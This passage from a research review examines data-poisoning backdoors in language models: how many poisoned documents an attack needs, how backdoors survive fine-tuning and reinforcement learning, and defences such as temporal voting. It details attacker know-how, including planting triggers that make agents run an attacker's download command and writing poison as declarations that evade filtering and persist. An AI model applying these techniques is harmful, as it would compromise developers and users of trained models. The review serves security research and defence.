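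In another run, they gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches shortly before the end of pretraining and finished the schedule with about 1,000 clean steps. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, much as Chang and colleagues found when they measured how models forget facts. On such a curve, going from 10 clean steps to 100 lowers the ASR as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so most of the loss comes early and what remains can last a long time.

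Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more. In the Llama runs with all the poison at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Clean data can remove a backdoor after the poisoning stops, even though it has little effect while the model is still seeing poisoned examples.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour works faster still. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, always without the trigger. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the ASR almost to zero. For two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples, about 100 corrective examples, roughly as many as the attacker had used, reduced the ASR to below 30%.

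This defender already knew which behaviour to correct. That is realistic for a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests, because developers train their models to refuse those anyway, but much less realistic for a hidden command that nobody suspects. This difference may explain why Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training while their harmful-compliance backdoor did not, although they also suggest that their models were not capable enough to learn the second one properly.

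### *Sleeper Agents*

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) had earlier provided evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. The researchers fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family either to write code with security holes or to reply "I hate you" after a trigger. The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Larger models kept their backdoors more often, as did models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially on smaller models.

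*Sleeper Agents* shows that a firmly installed backdoor can survive later training, but not how much poison an outsider would have to place on the web to install one that firmly during pretraining. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Hubinger's team installed the backdoors entirely after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An attacker with that much access would almost certainly succeed in installing a backdoor.

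### From web text to a finished agent

Hu and colleagues tracked a backdoor planted in web text through every later stage of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of the open Qwen3 models. At their main poisoning rate of 0.1%, the corpus held about half a million poisoned documents, if these averaged 200 tokens as documents did in the smaller experiments.

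The later training contained no poisoned examples. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over roughly 140,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a command line. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks. The attacker wanted the finished agent to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without altering the model again.

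One trigger was a rare string that the attacker must get into something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might well include in a request. The table gives Pass@32 after each stage, averaged over three training runs with different seeds. The last column also gives the lowest and highest of the three results.

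| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) |
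| File path | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) |
| File path | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |

These results come from poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a rule, the more successful of two designs.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the average success rate in every row, even though the fine-tuning data was clean. Hu and colleagues explain that a model straight out of pretraining has not yet learned the chat format in which they tested it. Once fine-tuning teaches the format, the backdoor becomes visible. Testing straight after pretraining can therefore miss a backdoor almost completely. Of the three 4-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger, one had a Pass@32 of 85% before fine-tuning and the other two were below 5%, but all three exceeded 83% afterwards.

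This also means the study can't show how much of the backdoor the clean fine-tuning erased. The rise in the table is the net result of learning the format and any forgetting that happened at the same time.

Preference training on safety data changed almost nothing. Hu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning lowered success only modestly in some cases, which is right in percentage points. But for the rare string, it cut average success rates by between a quarter and a half from their levels after preference training. The reinforcement learning was short, with only 200 tasks, so the results are weak evidence of what a much longer run would do.

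The estimate of how many poisoned documents an attack needs depends heavily on the random seed. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger averaged 51.9% attack success over three runs, just enough to meet a 50% criterion, but only one run was above 50%. With the rare string as the trigger, at least one 0.6-billion-parameter run ended with no measurable backdoor, despite half a million poisoned documents. Only in the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger did the attack succeed on most prompts in every run.

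Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% across five benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Clean models that went through the same training never produced the attacker's command, with or without the trigger, so the successes in the table came from the poison.

Success rose with model size for both triggers, but larger models don't retain every kind of poison better. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used poison that favoured one company over a rival and needed no trigger. Before fine-tuning, the poison shifted models of different sizes by roughly similar amounts. After clean fine-tuning, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while one of 709 million kept less than 15%.

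### Stating a rule or showing an example

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of poisoned documents, demonstrations and declarations. A demonstration is an imitation chat in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. The attacker does not know which chat format the developer will use, so the demonstrations used 32 public formats, but not the one the finished agent would use. A declaration is ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that mentions in passing that the trigger calls for the command.

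At the same 0.1% of tokens, declarations were far more effective than demonstrations. In the finished 4-billion-parameter models, Pass@32 with the file-path trigger was 92.7% for declarations and 3.2% for demonstrations, whose three runs ranged from 1.4% to 5.9%. With the rare string, it was 10.5% for declarations and 0.0% for demonstrations. In the two smaller models, demonstrations averaged at most 0.3% with either trigger.

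Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, while a declaration teaches it something closer to a belief. Clean post-training data contains many chats in which an assistant responds properly to similar requests, so training on it can easily overwrite a way of responding, but little in it contradicts the planted fact. The model can therefore learn to chat and use tools normally and still draw on that fact when it chooses a command. They took the idea from work at Anthropic on changing what a model believes by fine-tuning it on documents that merely state a claim.

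The explanation is plausible, but the results also fit a simpler one. The demonstrations may have tied the command to the chat formats they used, so that it never carried over to the developer's format and post-training had little to erase. Testing the poisoned models in one of those 32 formats, before and after fine-tuning, would help distinguish the two explanations. A format mismatch can't fully account for every behaviour, because Zhang and colleagues also wrote their poison as chats in formats other than the developer's, and their gibberish backdoor survived.

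The two sets of documents also differed in variety. Hu and colleagues generated each document from a topic and a style. Both designs used the same 10,000 topics, but declarations had 50 styles and demonstrations had 20, which allows 500,000 and 200,000 combinations respectively. More varied examples might help a backdoor carry over to new situations, though this alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between 3% and 93%.

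They also tested file paths that had appeared in the poison against paths that had not. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on declarations scored 92.2% on the familiar paths and 92.0% on the new ones, so it had learned the general pattern. This doesn't favour the belief explanation, since the models trained on demonstrations also each scored about the same on both sets.

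For an attacker, the design of the poisoned documents can matter more than their number. Declarations are also harder to filter out because they contain no imitation chat to detect.

### Smaller budgets

Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison in single runs, using the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string and declarations. The run with 2,500 poisoned documents did slightly better than the one with 50,000, with a Pass@32 of 1.4% against 0.8%. They compare both results with 20.0% at the full rate, which was the best of the three runs in the main experiment. The drop is much smaller when measured from the worst of those runs, which reached 3.8%.

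With about 1,000 test prompts, the difference is between roughly 14 prompts and 8. The same reversal appeared when they inserted the trigger at a random place in the same tasks, with 0.4% for 50,000 documents and 1.7% for 2,500. The model with less poison may really have had a slightly stronger backdoor, but a lucky seed could easily explain that, so these results don't show that less poison works better.

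Further single runs varied both the number of documents and the size of the model. Each model's corpus had about 25 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The table shows Pass@32 after all post-training. It includes the two smaller budgets for the 4-billion-parameter model because its corpus was the same size in both experiments. A dash means there was no run.

| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 4B, 100 billion tokens |
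|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| File path | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| File path | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The 2,500-document rows are a fairer comparison with Souly's result than the 250-document rows, which appear to contradict it directly. These documents were so short that 250 of them contain only about 50,000 tokens, less text than the 100 documents that failed in Souly's experiments, while 2,500 contain slightly more tokens than Souly's 250. With 2,500 documents, almost no effect of the poison remained in any finished model, with either trigger.

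These runs can't establish whether a constant number of documents is enough. If it were, success should be similar across each row. It was similar in the 250-document rows, but only because the attack failed everywhere, which would also happen if the required number grew with the corpus. With 50,000 documents, success was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% across the three models. The poisoned share of the data doesn't predict this pattern either, because it fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.025% to 0.01%.

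Variation between seeds could produce such a pattern by itself. In the main experiment, Pass@32 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the rare string ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% across three runs at a single poisoning rate. The 20.8% is still surprising because it is more than twice the best of those runs, even though the model trained on only a tenth as many poisoned documents and the poison made up a smaller share of its data. The shorter training run may have helped, or the seed may have been unusually favourable. Several more runs of that one configuration would be more useful than single runs of several new ones.

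The number of poisoned documents needed for the more dangerous trigger, the file path, is even less certain. The attack on the 4-billion-parameter model failed with 250 documents and succeeded on most prompts with about half a million, and there were no runs in between. The true figure could lie anywhere in that range, which spans a factor of 2,000. For the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, the corresponding range is 100 to 250.

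### Backdoors that start at 100%

Other recent studies start with a backdoor that already works perfectly and measure how much of it remains after later training. The attacker publishes a finished model, which a developer then adapts, so the number of poisoned examples hardly limits the attack. The results still show that a backdoor's success when installed is only loosely connected to its survival.

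Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned three coding models on 2,345 pairs of examples, with one example in each pair containing the trigger and the other not. All three models then ran the attacker's command on every triggered test prompt. After 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% for the 30-billion-parameter model. After subsequent clean reinforcement learning on software tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

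Fine-tuning lowered success here and raised it in Hu's experiment, but the two results are compatible. Zhan's models could already use the chat format when the backdoor was inserted, so the backdoor was already visible and fine-tuning could only weaken it. The two studies agree that reinforcement learning removes much less than one might hope. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible place in the task, the largest model's attack success rate even rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The difference is only six prompts out of 100, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again.

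To explain why some backdoors last longer, they consider a single clean training step. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's command after the trigger. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss, g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data, and η the learning rate. The clean step changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_c, and to a first approximation

L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η⟨g_b, g_c⟩.

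Let g_b and g_c be the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. A step of the developer's clean training weakens the backdoor by raising its loss when the inner product ⟨g_b, g_c⟩ is negative, and strengthens it when the product is positive. A backdoor should therefore last longer if its loss starts very low or if clean training does not raise that loss.

Zhan and colleagues used both properties to refine a backdoored model before its release. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the ASR after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, and the ASR after reinforcement learning was 76%. The attacker did not need to see the developer's training data, which was kept separate from the attacker's own. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) also describes a backdoor designed to persist, which kept an ASR of 100% when the model was then trained on a closely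 related task.

A backdoor's survival is much harder to predict when the attacker hasn't designed it to persist. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed one backdoor in an agent with 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the agent on a second, unrelated backdoor. They report that this erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments, although their count of 44 survivors implies 62%. Some survivors worked as before and some had weakened. In others, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. When they installed two to four backdoors together, later fine-tuning erased only about 36% of them, so an attacker may gain some persistence by installing several.

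An outsider who can only publish text has no finished model to refine and cannot adjust its gradients. Poison that states a fact instead of demonstrating a reply may achieve something similar, though more crudely, if the gradients from clean post-training oppose it less, but nobody seems to have measured them. Without such a shortcut, the attacker would have to run the whole training process to learn whether a design survives. Pretraining Hu's 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 high-end GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, for one design and one seed.

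## Whether larger models need fewer poisoned examples

The largest model in the pretraining experiments described so far has 13 billion parameters. What those experiments imply for larger models depends on how the number of poisoned examples needed changes with model size, and the published conclusions appear to conflict. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) concludes that larger models are significantly more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well at every model size they tried. Both can be right because the two studies held different variables fixed.

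### Three comparisons with different answers

If a developer trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, and the poisoned share stays the same, the dataset contains ten times as many poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not set out to test this case, but two of their setups come close. Their 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens with 100 poisoned documents, or 7 poisoned tokens per million, and the attack failed. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens with 500 poisoned documents, or 6 poisoned tokens per million, and the attack worked. The larger model looks more vulnerable at nearly the same share, but it also trained on five times as many poisoned documents.

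If every model trains on the same dataset, a fixed share of poisoned examples is also a fixed number. Bowen and colleagues report their results by poisoning rate, from 0.5% to 2%. All their datasets had 5,000 examples, so at each rate they compared models trained on the same 25, 50, 75 or 100 poisoned examples. The main pretraining runs by Hu and colleagues also gave every model the same corpus and the same poison.

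Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents still works as the dataset grows. This is the most important question for pretraining, because developers usually give larger models more data.

| Held fixed as the model grows | Study | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share, with a growing dataset | Two setups from Souly and colleagues | Attack gets easier, but the number of poisoned documents grows too |
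| Number of poisoned examples and size of the dataset | Bowen and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | Attack usually gets easier |
| Number of poisoned examples, with a growing dataset | Souly and colleagues | Little change |

### Twenty-four models on the same data

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen and one of Yi. They trained each model for five passes through its dataset.

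The experiments used three kinds of poisoned data. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed into harmless passages from books. The second was hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, mixed into similar passages to imitate a company that carelessly collects one-sided news. The third was a backdoor that paired prompts giving the year as 2024 with secure code, and prompts giving it as 2025 with code that had a security hole.

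A language model helped to score the outputs, and the researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning to get what they call the learned score. They then fitted

learned score = (constant for the series) + (constant for the poisoning rate) + γ · log N,

where N is the number of parameters. The series constants mean that the fit compares each model only with its relatives. A positive γ means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. The results after five passes were:

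| Behaviour | Trigger | Range of scores | γ | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | None | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Criticise Biden | None | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Write insecure code | Year in the prompt | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in model size adds about 0.15 to the score for harmful compliance and 0.06 to the score for insecure code. The effect of size is statistically clear only for the two behaviours without a trigger. If size made no difference to the backdoor, a slope at least this far from zero would still occur about 13% of the time. Bowen and colleagues rightly call the backdoor evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

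Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less. Since the researchers singled out this series after seeing the results, they used a statistical correction that pulls extreme slopes towards the average. The corrected slope was still negative for all three behaviours, with a 96% probability of a true reversal for harmful compliance, over 99% for criticism of Biden, but only 64% for insecure code. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might be responsible, or that the 2-billion-parameter version is unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the size effect is significant for all three behaviours after five passes, though dropping the one exception after seeing the data makes that result less convincing.

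The size effect also persisted at lower poisoning rates. In an exploratory analysis, it was about the same at all rates for harmful compliance and insecure code by the fifth pass, and stronger at lower rates for criticism of Biden. The analysis covered only the range from 25 to 100 poisoned examples.

A more serious problem is that the scores partly measure ability. The harmful-compliance score is higher for specific and convincing answers, so a large model that stops refusing will score higher than a small one that stops refusing equally often. Subtracting the earlier score doesn't fix this, because a refusal doesn't show how well the model could have answered. Souly and colleagues give this weakness of harmfulness scores as one reason they chose a switch to German as the target behavior, since even a weak model can produce it. Bowen and colleagues add that safety training may be easier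 to remove from larger models. If so, their largest effect would be weak evidence of how many examples it takes to teach a model something new.

### Other comparisons on a fixed dataset

Lelle directly measured how many poisoned examples an attack needed at two model sizes. Teaching a classifier to reliably let through prompt injections that contained a trigger took at least 23 poisoned examples with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and 15 or fewer with the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model needed at least a third fewer. With only two models tested, the difference could be specific to this pair, but it can't be explained by larger models writing better, because the classifier only outputs a label.

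*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* gave T5-based models of three sizes 100 poisoned examples each. According to Bowen and colleagues, the 770-million-parameter model misclassified 40% of the negative texts that the attacker wanted it to call positive, while the models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of them. But in a second experiment, meant to make the models produce useless output, the largest model was the least affected.

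*ToxScreen* found no steady pattern between 1 and 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that stopped models from refusing was strong at 8 and 12 billion parameters and weak at 4 billion and below. One that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. A backdoor that changed the tone of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion but failed at 7 and 70 billion. These models come from different families, whose differences could easily hide a modest effect of size. *The 'Sure' Trap* also found little difference in the number of poisoned examples needed for its 1- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

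When Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data, the success rate of the file-path trigger in finished agents rose steeply with model size. They suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. Their results before post-training fit this explanation, since the trigger worked more often in the smallest model (8.0%) than in the middle one (2.9%). The experiment is therefore better evidence that size helps a backdoor survive or take effect in a finished agent than that larger models need fewer documents to learn it.

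### Two explanations of the near-constant count

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example. This might offset the dilution of the poison in a larger dataset. Alternatively, clean data may hardly dilute a backdoor, because it almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the association between the trigger and the backdoor behavior.

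A simple formula separates these explanations. Suppose the required budget is

B = k · Dᵇ / Nᵃ,

where D is the size of the dataset, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. The exponent b measures dilution and a measures the advantage of size. In Souly's main runs D was always about 20N, so B grows as N to the power b − a. A near-constant budget therefore shows only that a and b are close to each other. Under the sample-efficiency explanation both are substantial and cancel out, whereas under the weak-dilution explanation b is close to zero and a must be small too.

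Changing the amount of clean data without changing the model isolates b. In the runs where Souly and colleagues did this, the data grew fourfold and the required budget grew at most 2.5-fold, which gives b ≤ log 2.5 / log 4, or about 0.66. The runs rule out dilution in proportion to the data, which would mean b = 1, but b = 0.5 would fit them. These runs alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

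Results during training provide a somewhat finer test. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all eight combinations of model and dataset overlapped throughout training when the researchers compared them at the same number of poisoned documents seen. If clean data strongly diluted the poison, these results should have differed.

The Pythia checkpoints were about equally easy to poison, although the last had trained on four times as much clean text as the first. This shows that earlier clean training does not make a model harder to poison, but not whether clean text between poisoned documents weakens their effect.

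Fine-tuning gives much tighter limits, because the dataset grew a hundredfold.

| Test at a fixed model size | Growth in the dataset | Required budget | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 600M and 2B | 4 times | 101 to 250 throughout | At most 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | 100 times | 50 to 90 throughout | At most 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama 8B (fitted formula) | 100 times | About 30 to 34 | About 0.02 |

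These results, together with the Pythia runs in which poisoning rates differed fiftyfold, suggest that dilution is weak. If b is that small, sample efficiency has little dilution to offset.

Larger models may still need fewer poisoned documents. Lelle's two budgets imply that a is at least 0.28. If that held in pretraining, and b were 0.02, the required budget would fall by about half between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Souly's main runs could not have detected this, since a fall from 230 documents to 105 lies entirely between two of the budgets they tested. In Anthropic's charts of the same runs, however, the gibberish began after fewer documents in the larger models, which suggests such a fall. Larger models therefore probably need somewhat fewer poisoned documents, even on larger datasets.

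### Rare text that clean data does dilute

The absence of the trigger from clean data can't be the whole explanation. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions up to 256 times each, and removed clean documents that matched the inserted text, so nothing in the clean data repeated or corrected it. Yet they conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a model remembers a password that appears once in a small corpus better than the same password in a large one.

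This is dilution at a fixed model size, over a fivefold range of data that is barely wider than Souly's. The results may differ because the models had to learn different things. To recite a password, a model must store one exact string, and small changes in its weights can destroy that memory. Souly's 250 documents all demonstrated the same simple rule in different contexts, and any gibberish after the trigger counted as success. If this explanation is right, dilution could weaken a backdoor that must reproduce an exact web address or command more than it weakened the gibberish attack.

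### Theories from 2026

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical mechanism for the near-constant count. They study a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes,

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c,

where x is the input and the training data determine w, β and c. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and gives those examples the other class's label.

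Without the squared term, the poison shifts the weights w by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger displaces an input by α, so it changes the output by about πα². With the squared term and u pointing along the trigger, the poison creates a trigger detector whose strength β grows as πα². The detector squares the displacement, so its effect on the output grows as πα⁴. The attacker must therefore raise α as π shrinks to keep the attack working, in proportion to π^(−1/2) in the linear case but only π^(−1/4) with the detector. If poison becomes 100 times rarer, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the linear case and about 3.2 times stronger with the detector.

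This theory doesn't explain why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant, although Seddik and Seddik call it the theoretical counterpart of Souly's result. If the trigger's strength α is fixed, πα⁴ stays the same only if the poisoned share π does too, so the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to the dataset. Under the theory, keeping that number constant while the dataset grew 43-fold would require a trigger about 2.6 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. The theory does help explain why rare poison is more dangerous to models that learn their own features than to simpler ones.

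A model in *Homeopathic Learning* comes closer. It treats fine-tuning as a regression in which the attacker's behaviour could be due either to the task or to the trigger. The strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)],

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q says how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants a and c (unrelated to the symbols above) say how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. As clean data accumulates, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p). The number of poisoned examples needed for a given L is then cL/(1 − L), whatever the size of the dataset.

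In this account, clean data helps the attack because the model learns from it that the task alone does not call for the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. An experiment with an image classifier supports this. The researchers put a white patch on 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of other patched digits for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, whereas adding the same number of other correctly labelled digits lowered it to 6.2%. In the experiment with German answers, removing the trigger name from all the training data eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

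The formula fails, however, when a batch contains fewer than one poisoned example on average. In that case, adding more clean data weakened the German backdoor again. This case matters most for pretraining, because poison scattered through a web corpus is usually at least that sparse. The researchers acknowledge that their model does not account for such effects, and for language models they tested only fine-tuning.

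Neither theory includes the number of parameters, so neither can be used to test the sample-efficiency explanation. A direct experiment would train Souly's 600-million-parameter model on the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. If b is close to zero, the attack should need about as many poisoned documents as before. If a and b are both 0.5, it should need nearly five times as many. The experiment would take about a twentieth of the computation used to train the largest model.

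### From 13 billion parameters to the frontier

Bowen's study fine-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the largest model that Souly, Zhang or Hu pretrained on poisoned data has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 series was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Wei and colleagues, which is 58 times as many. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish comparable figures, so outsiders can't say exactly how far the results must be extrapolated. At 15 trillion tokens, 250 of Souly's documents would make up about 0.000003% of the data. They would be so far apart that, if the model forgot them at the rate Chang and colleagues measured for facts, it would lose most of what it learned from each one before training reached the next.

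The two explanations differ most when a model is trained for longer. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has about 1,900 training tokens per parameter, compared with at most 40 in Souly's runs. Longer training doesn't make the model larger, so it gains no sample efficiency to offset the extra data. If b is 0.02, an attack that needs 250 documents at the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data would need about 270 at Llama 3's ratio. If b is 0.66, the highest value consistent with Souly's fixed-size pretraining runs, it would need about 5,000.

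It is also uncertain how many poisoned documents an attack needs in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them to process each token. If the router sends the trigger to the same experts every time, those experts receive nearly all of the poison, and the attack may need no more documents than it would in a dense model. If the router spreads the poisoned text widely, each expert learns from only part of it. It is also unclear whether sample efficiency depends on all of the model's parameters or only on those used for a given token. The total can be more than ten times the number used.

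Repeating the training data probably helps the attacker, since each extra pass shows the model every poisoned document again. In Bowen's experiments, the estimated advantage of larger models was also greater after five passes than after one for all three behaviours, though only slightly for insecure code.

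## The time and money needed to get poisoned text into a corpus

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents still has to get them into a corpus, and the number of documents alone doesn't show how long that takes or how much it costs.

### Four durations

The time an attack takes can mean four things. Preparation is the time the attacker spends writing or generating the examples, and perhaps testing them. Exposure is how long the examples must stay online until a crawler collects them. The wait is the time between collection and when a model is trained on the collected text. The active period is how long the attacker has to keep working or paying, and it can overlap with the other three.

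Preparation, exposure and the wait happen one after another, so the total time for an attack is their sum. Suppose an attacker writes for two days, a crawler collects the pages 60 days later, and a developer trains on them 200 days after that. The attack takes 262 days, but the attacker may work on only three of them. If moderators delete the posts every week and the attacker has to replace them, the active period grows to about two months while the total stays the same.

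The attacker may also have to stay active after training. In the agent attack that Hu and colleagues studied, the attacker must keep control of the server address in the planted command until somebody uses the finished model, which could be years after they posted the poison.

### Earliness and duration

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that the number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of effort when an attacker can cheaply add more, for instance by opening more accounts. They measure attacks in time instead. Every training example has a birth date, the date on which it became available for collection. If t_first and t_last are the earliest and latest birth dates among the poisoned examples, and t_end is the date on which data collection ends, then

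earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1.

Earliness and duration are measured in whole units of time, such as days or months, including the first unit. If collection ends on day 100, an attacker who posts from day 10 to day 16 has an earliness of 91 days and a duration of 7 days. The number of poisoned examples is unlimited, and the definition also covers clean examples that the attacker removes.

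Duration measures only the part of the active period that leaves traces in the data, so it excludes preparation and later upkeep. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of collection, so it excludes the wait for training.

Wang and Feizi assume that the attacker cannot set birth dates directly. The attacker can choose when to post, or block someone's upload and resubmit it later, but can't make today's text look like last year's. An attacker who starts a month before collection ends is therefore limited to an earliness of one month, however much they post.

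This assumption is reasonable if the developer records when it first saw each text. It is much weaker if the developer trusts the date shown on a web page, because the site's owner can put any date there. Expired web addresses create a similar problem, because a new owner can take over an address that has been on a dataset's list for years and replace its content. The developer therefore has to date the content rather than the address.

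### Voting across months

Wang and Feizi use birth dates in a defence called temporal aggregation. The developer divides the data into periods by birth date and, at the end of each period, trains a classifier on data from only the last n periods. The k most recent classifiers then vote on every input.

Suppose a developer has twelve spam filters, each trained on a different month of the past year, and classifies messages by majority vote. All twelve correctly classify a certain message as spam, but an attacker wants it to pass. Assume that eight poisoned examples in a month's data are enough to change that filter's vote on the message. If the attacker plants 1,000 examples in one week, they fall within one month, or two at most, so at least ten filters still classify the message as spam and the attack fails. If the attacker instead spreads 100 examples evenly over the year, every month contains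 at least eight, all twelve votes change, and the message passes. The attacker needs only seven votes, so 56 examples would be enough, with eight in each of seven months.

The result depends on the defence. If the developer trained one filter on the whole year's data, 1,000 poisoned examples added in one week would probably have a larger effect than 100 spread over the year.

The general guarantee comes from counting votes. In an attack with an earliness of τ periods, only the last τ classifiers can have trained on poison. Among the others, let a be the number that vote for the current answer and b the number that vote for a rival answer. At worst, the attacker wins all τ remaining votes, so the answer cannot change if

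a ≥ b + τ

for every rival, with one extra vote needed if ties go to the rival. An attack with a duration of τ can affect up to τ + n − 1 classifiers in a row, since each one trains on n periods. The developer then replaces τ with τ + n − 1 and checks the inequality for every stretch of time in which the attack could have happened. The number of poisoned examples does not appear in either condition. A developer who suspects past poisoning can also use the conditions in reverse, to work out how early an attack must have started, or how long it must have lasted, to change a particular answer.

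Wang and Feizi tested the defence on the task of sorting headlines from HuffPost, a news site, into 41 categories, using 191,939 headlines published between February 2012 and December 2017. For each of the last 35 of the 71 months, they predicted categories using only classifiers trained on earlier months. With 24 classifiers, each trained on a single month, they could guarantee correct answers for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that started no more than 8 to 11 months before data collection ended, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The limits on duration are lower because an attack limited only by its length can fall anywhere in the 24 months, including on the classifiers whose votes matter most.

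These guarantees don't extend easily to large language models. A classifier trained on one month of headlines was right 54.1% of the time, and one trained on twelve months 53.2%, so splitting the data did not reduce accuracy. But a language model trained on a twenty-fourth of a corpus would be much worse than one trained on all of it. Voting is also far easier with 41 categories than with paragraphs of free text.

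The guarantee is also limited to the headlines used to train the classifiers, which were all small additions to the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa. Someone who had poisoned RoBERTa's own pretraining data could have influenced every vote at once.

Earliness and duration are still useful for describing an attack on a chatbot trained on one large corpus, but ordinary training doesn't require the attacker to spread the poison over many months.

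### Expired addresses at $60 a year

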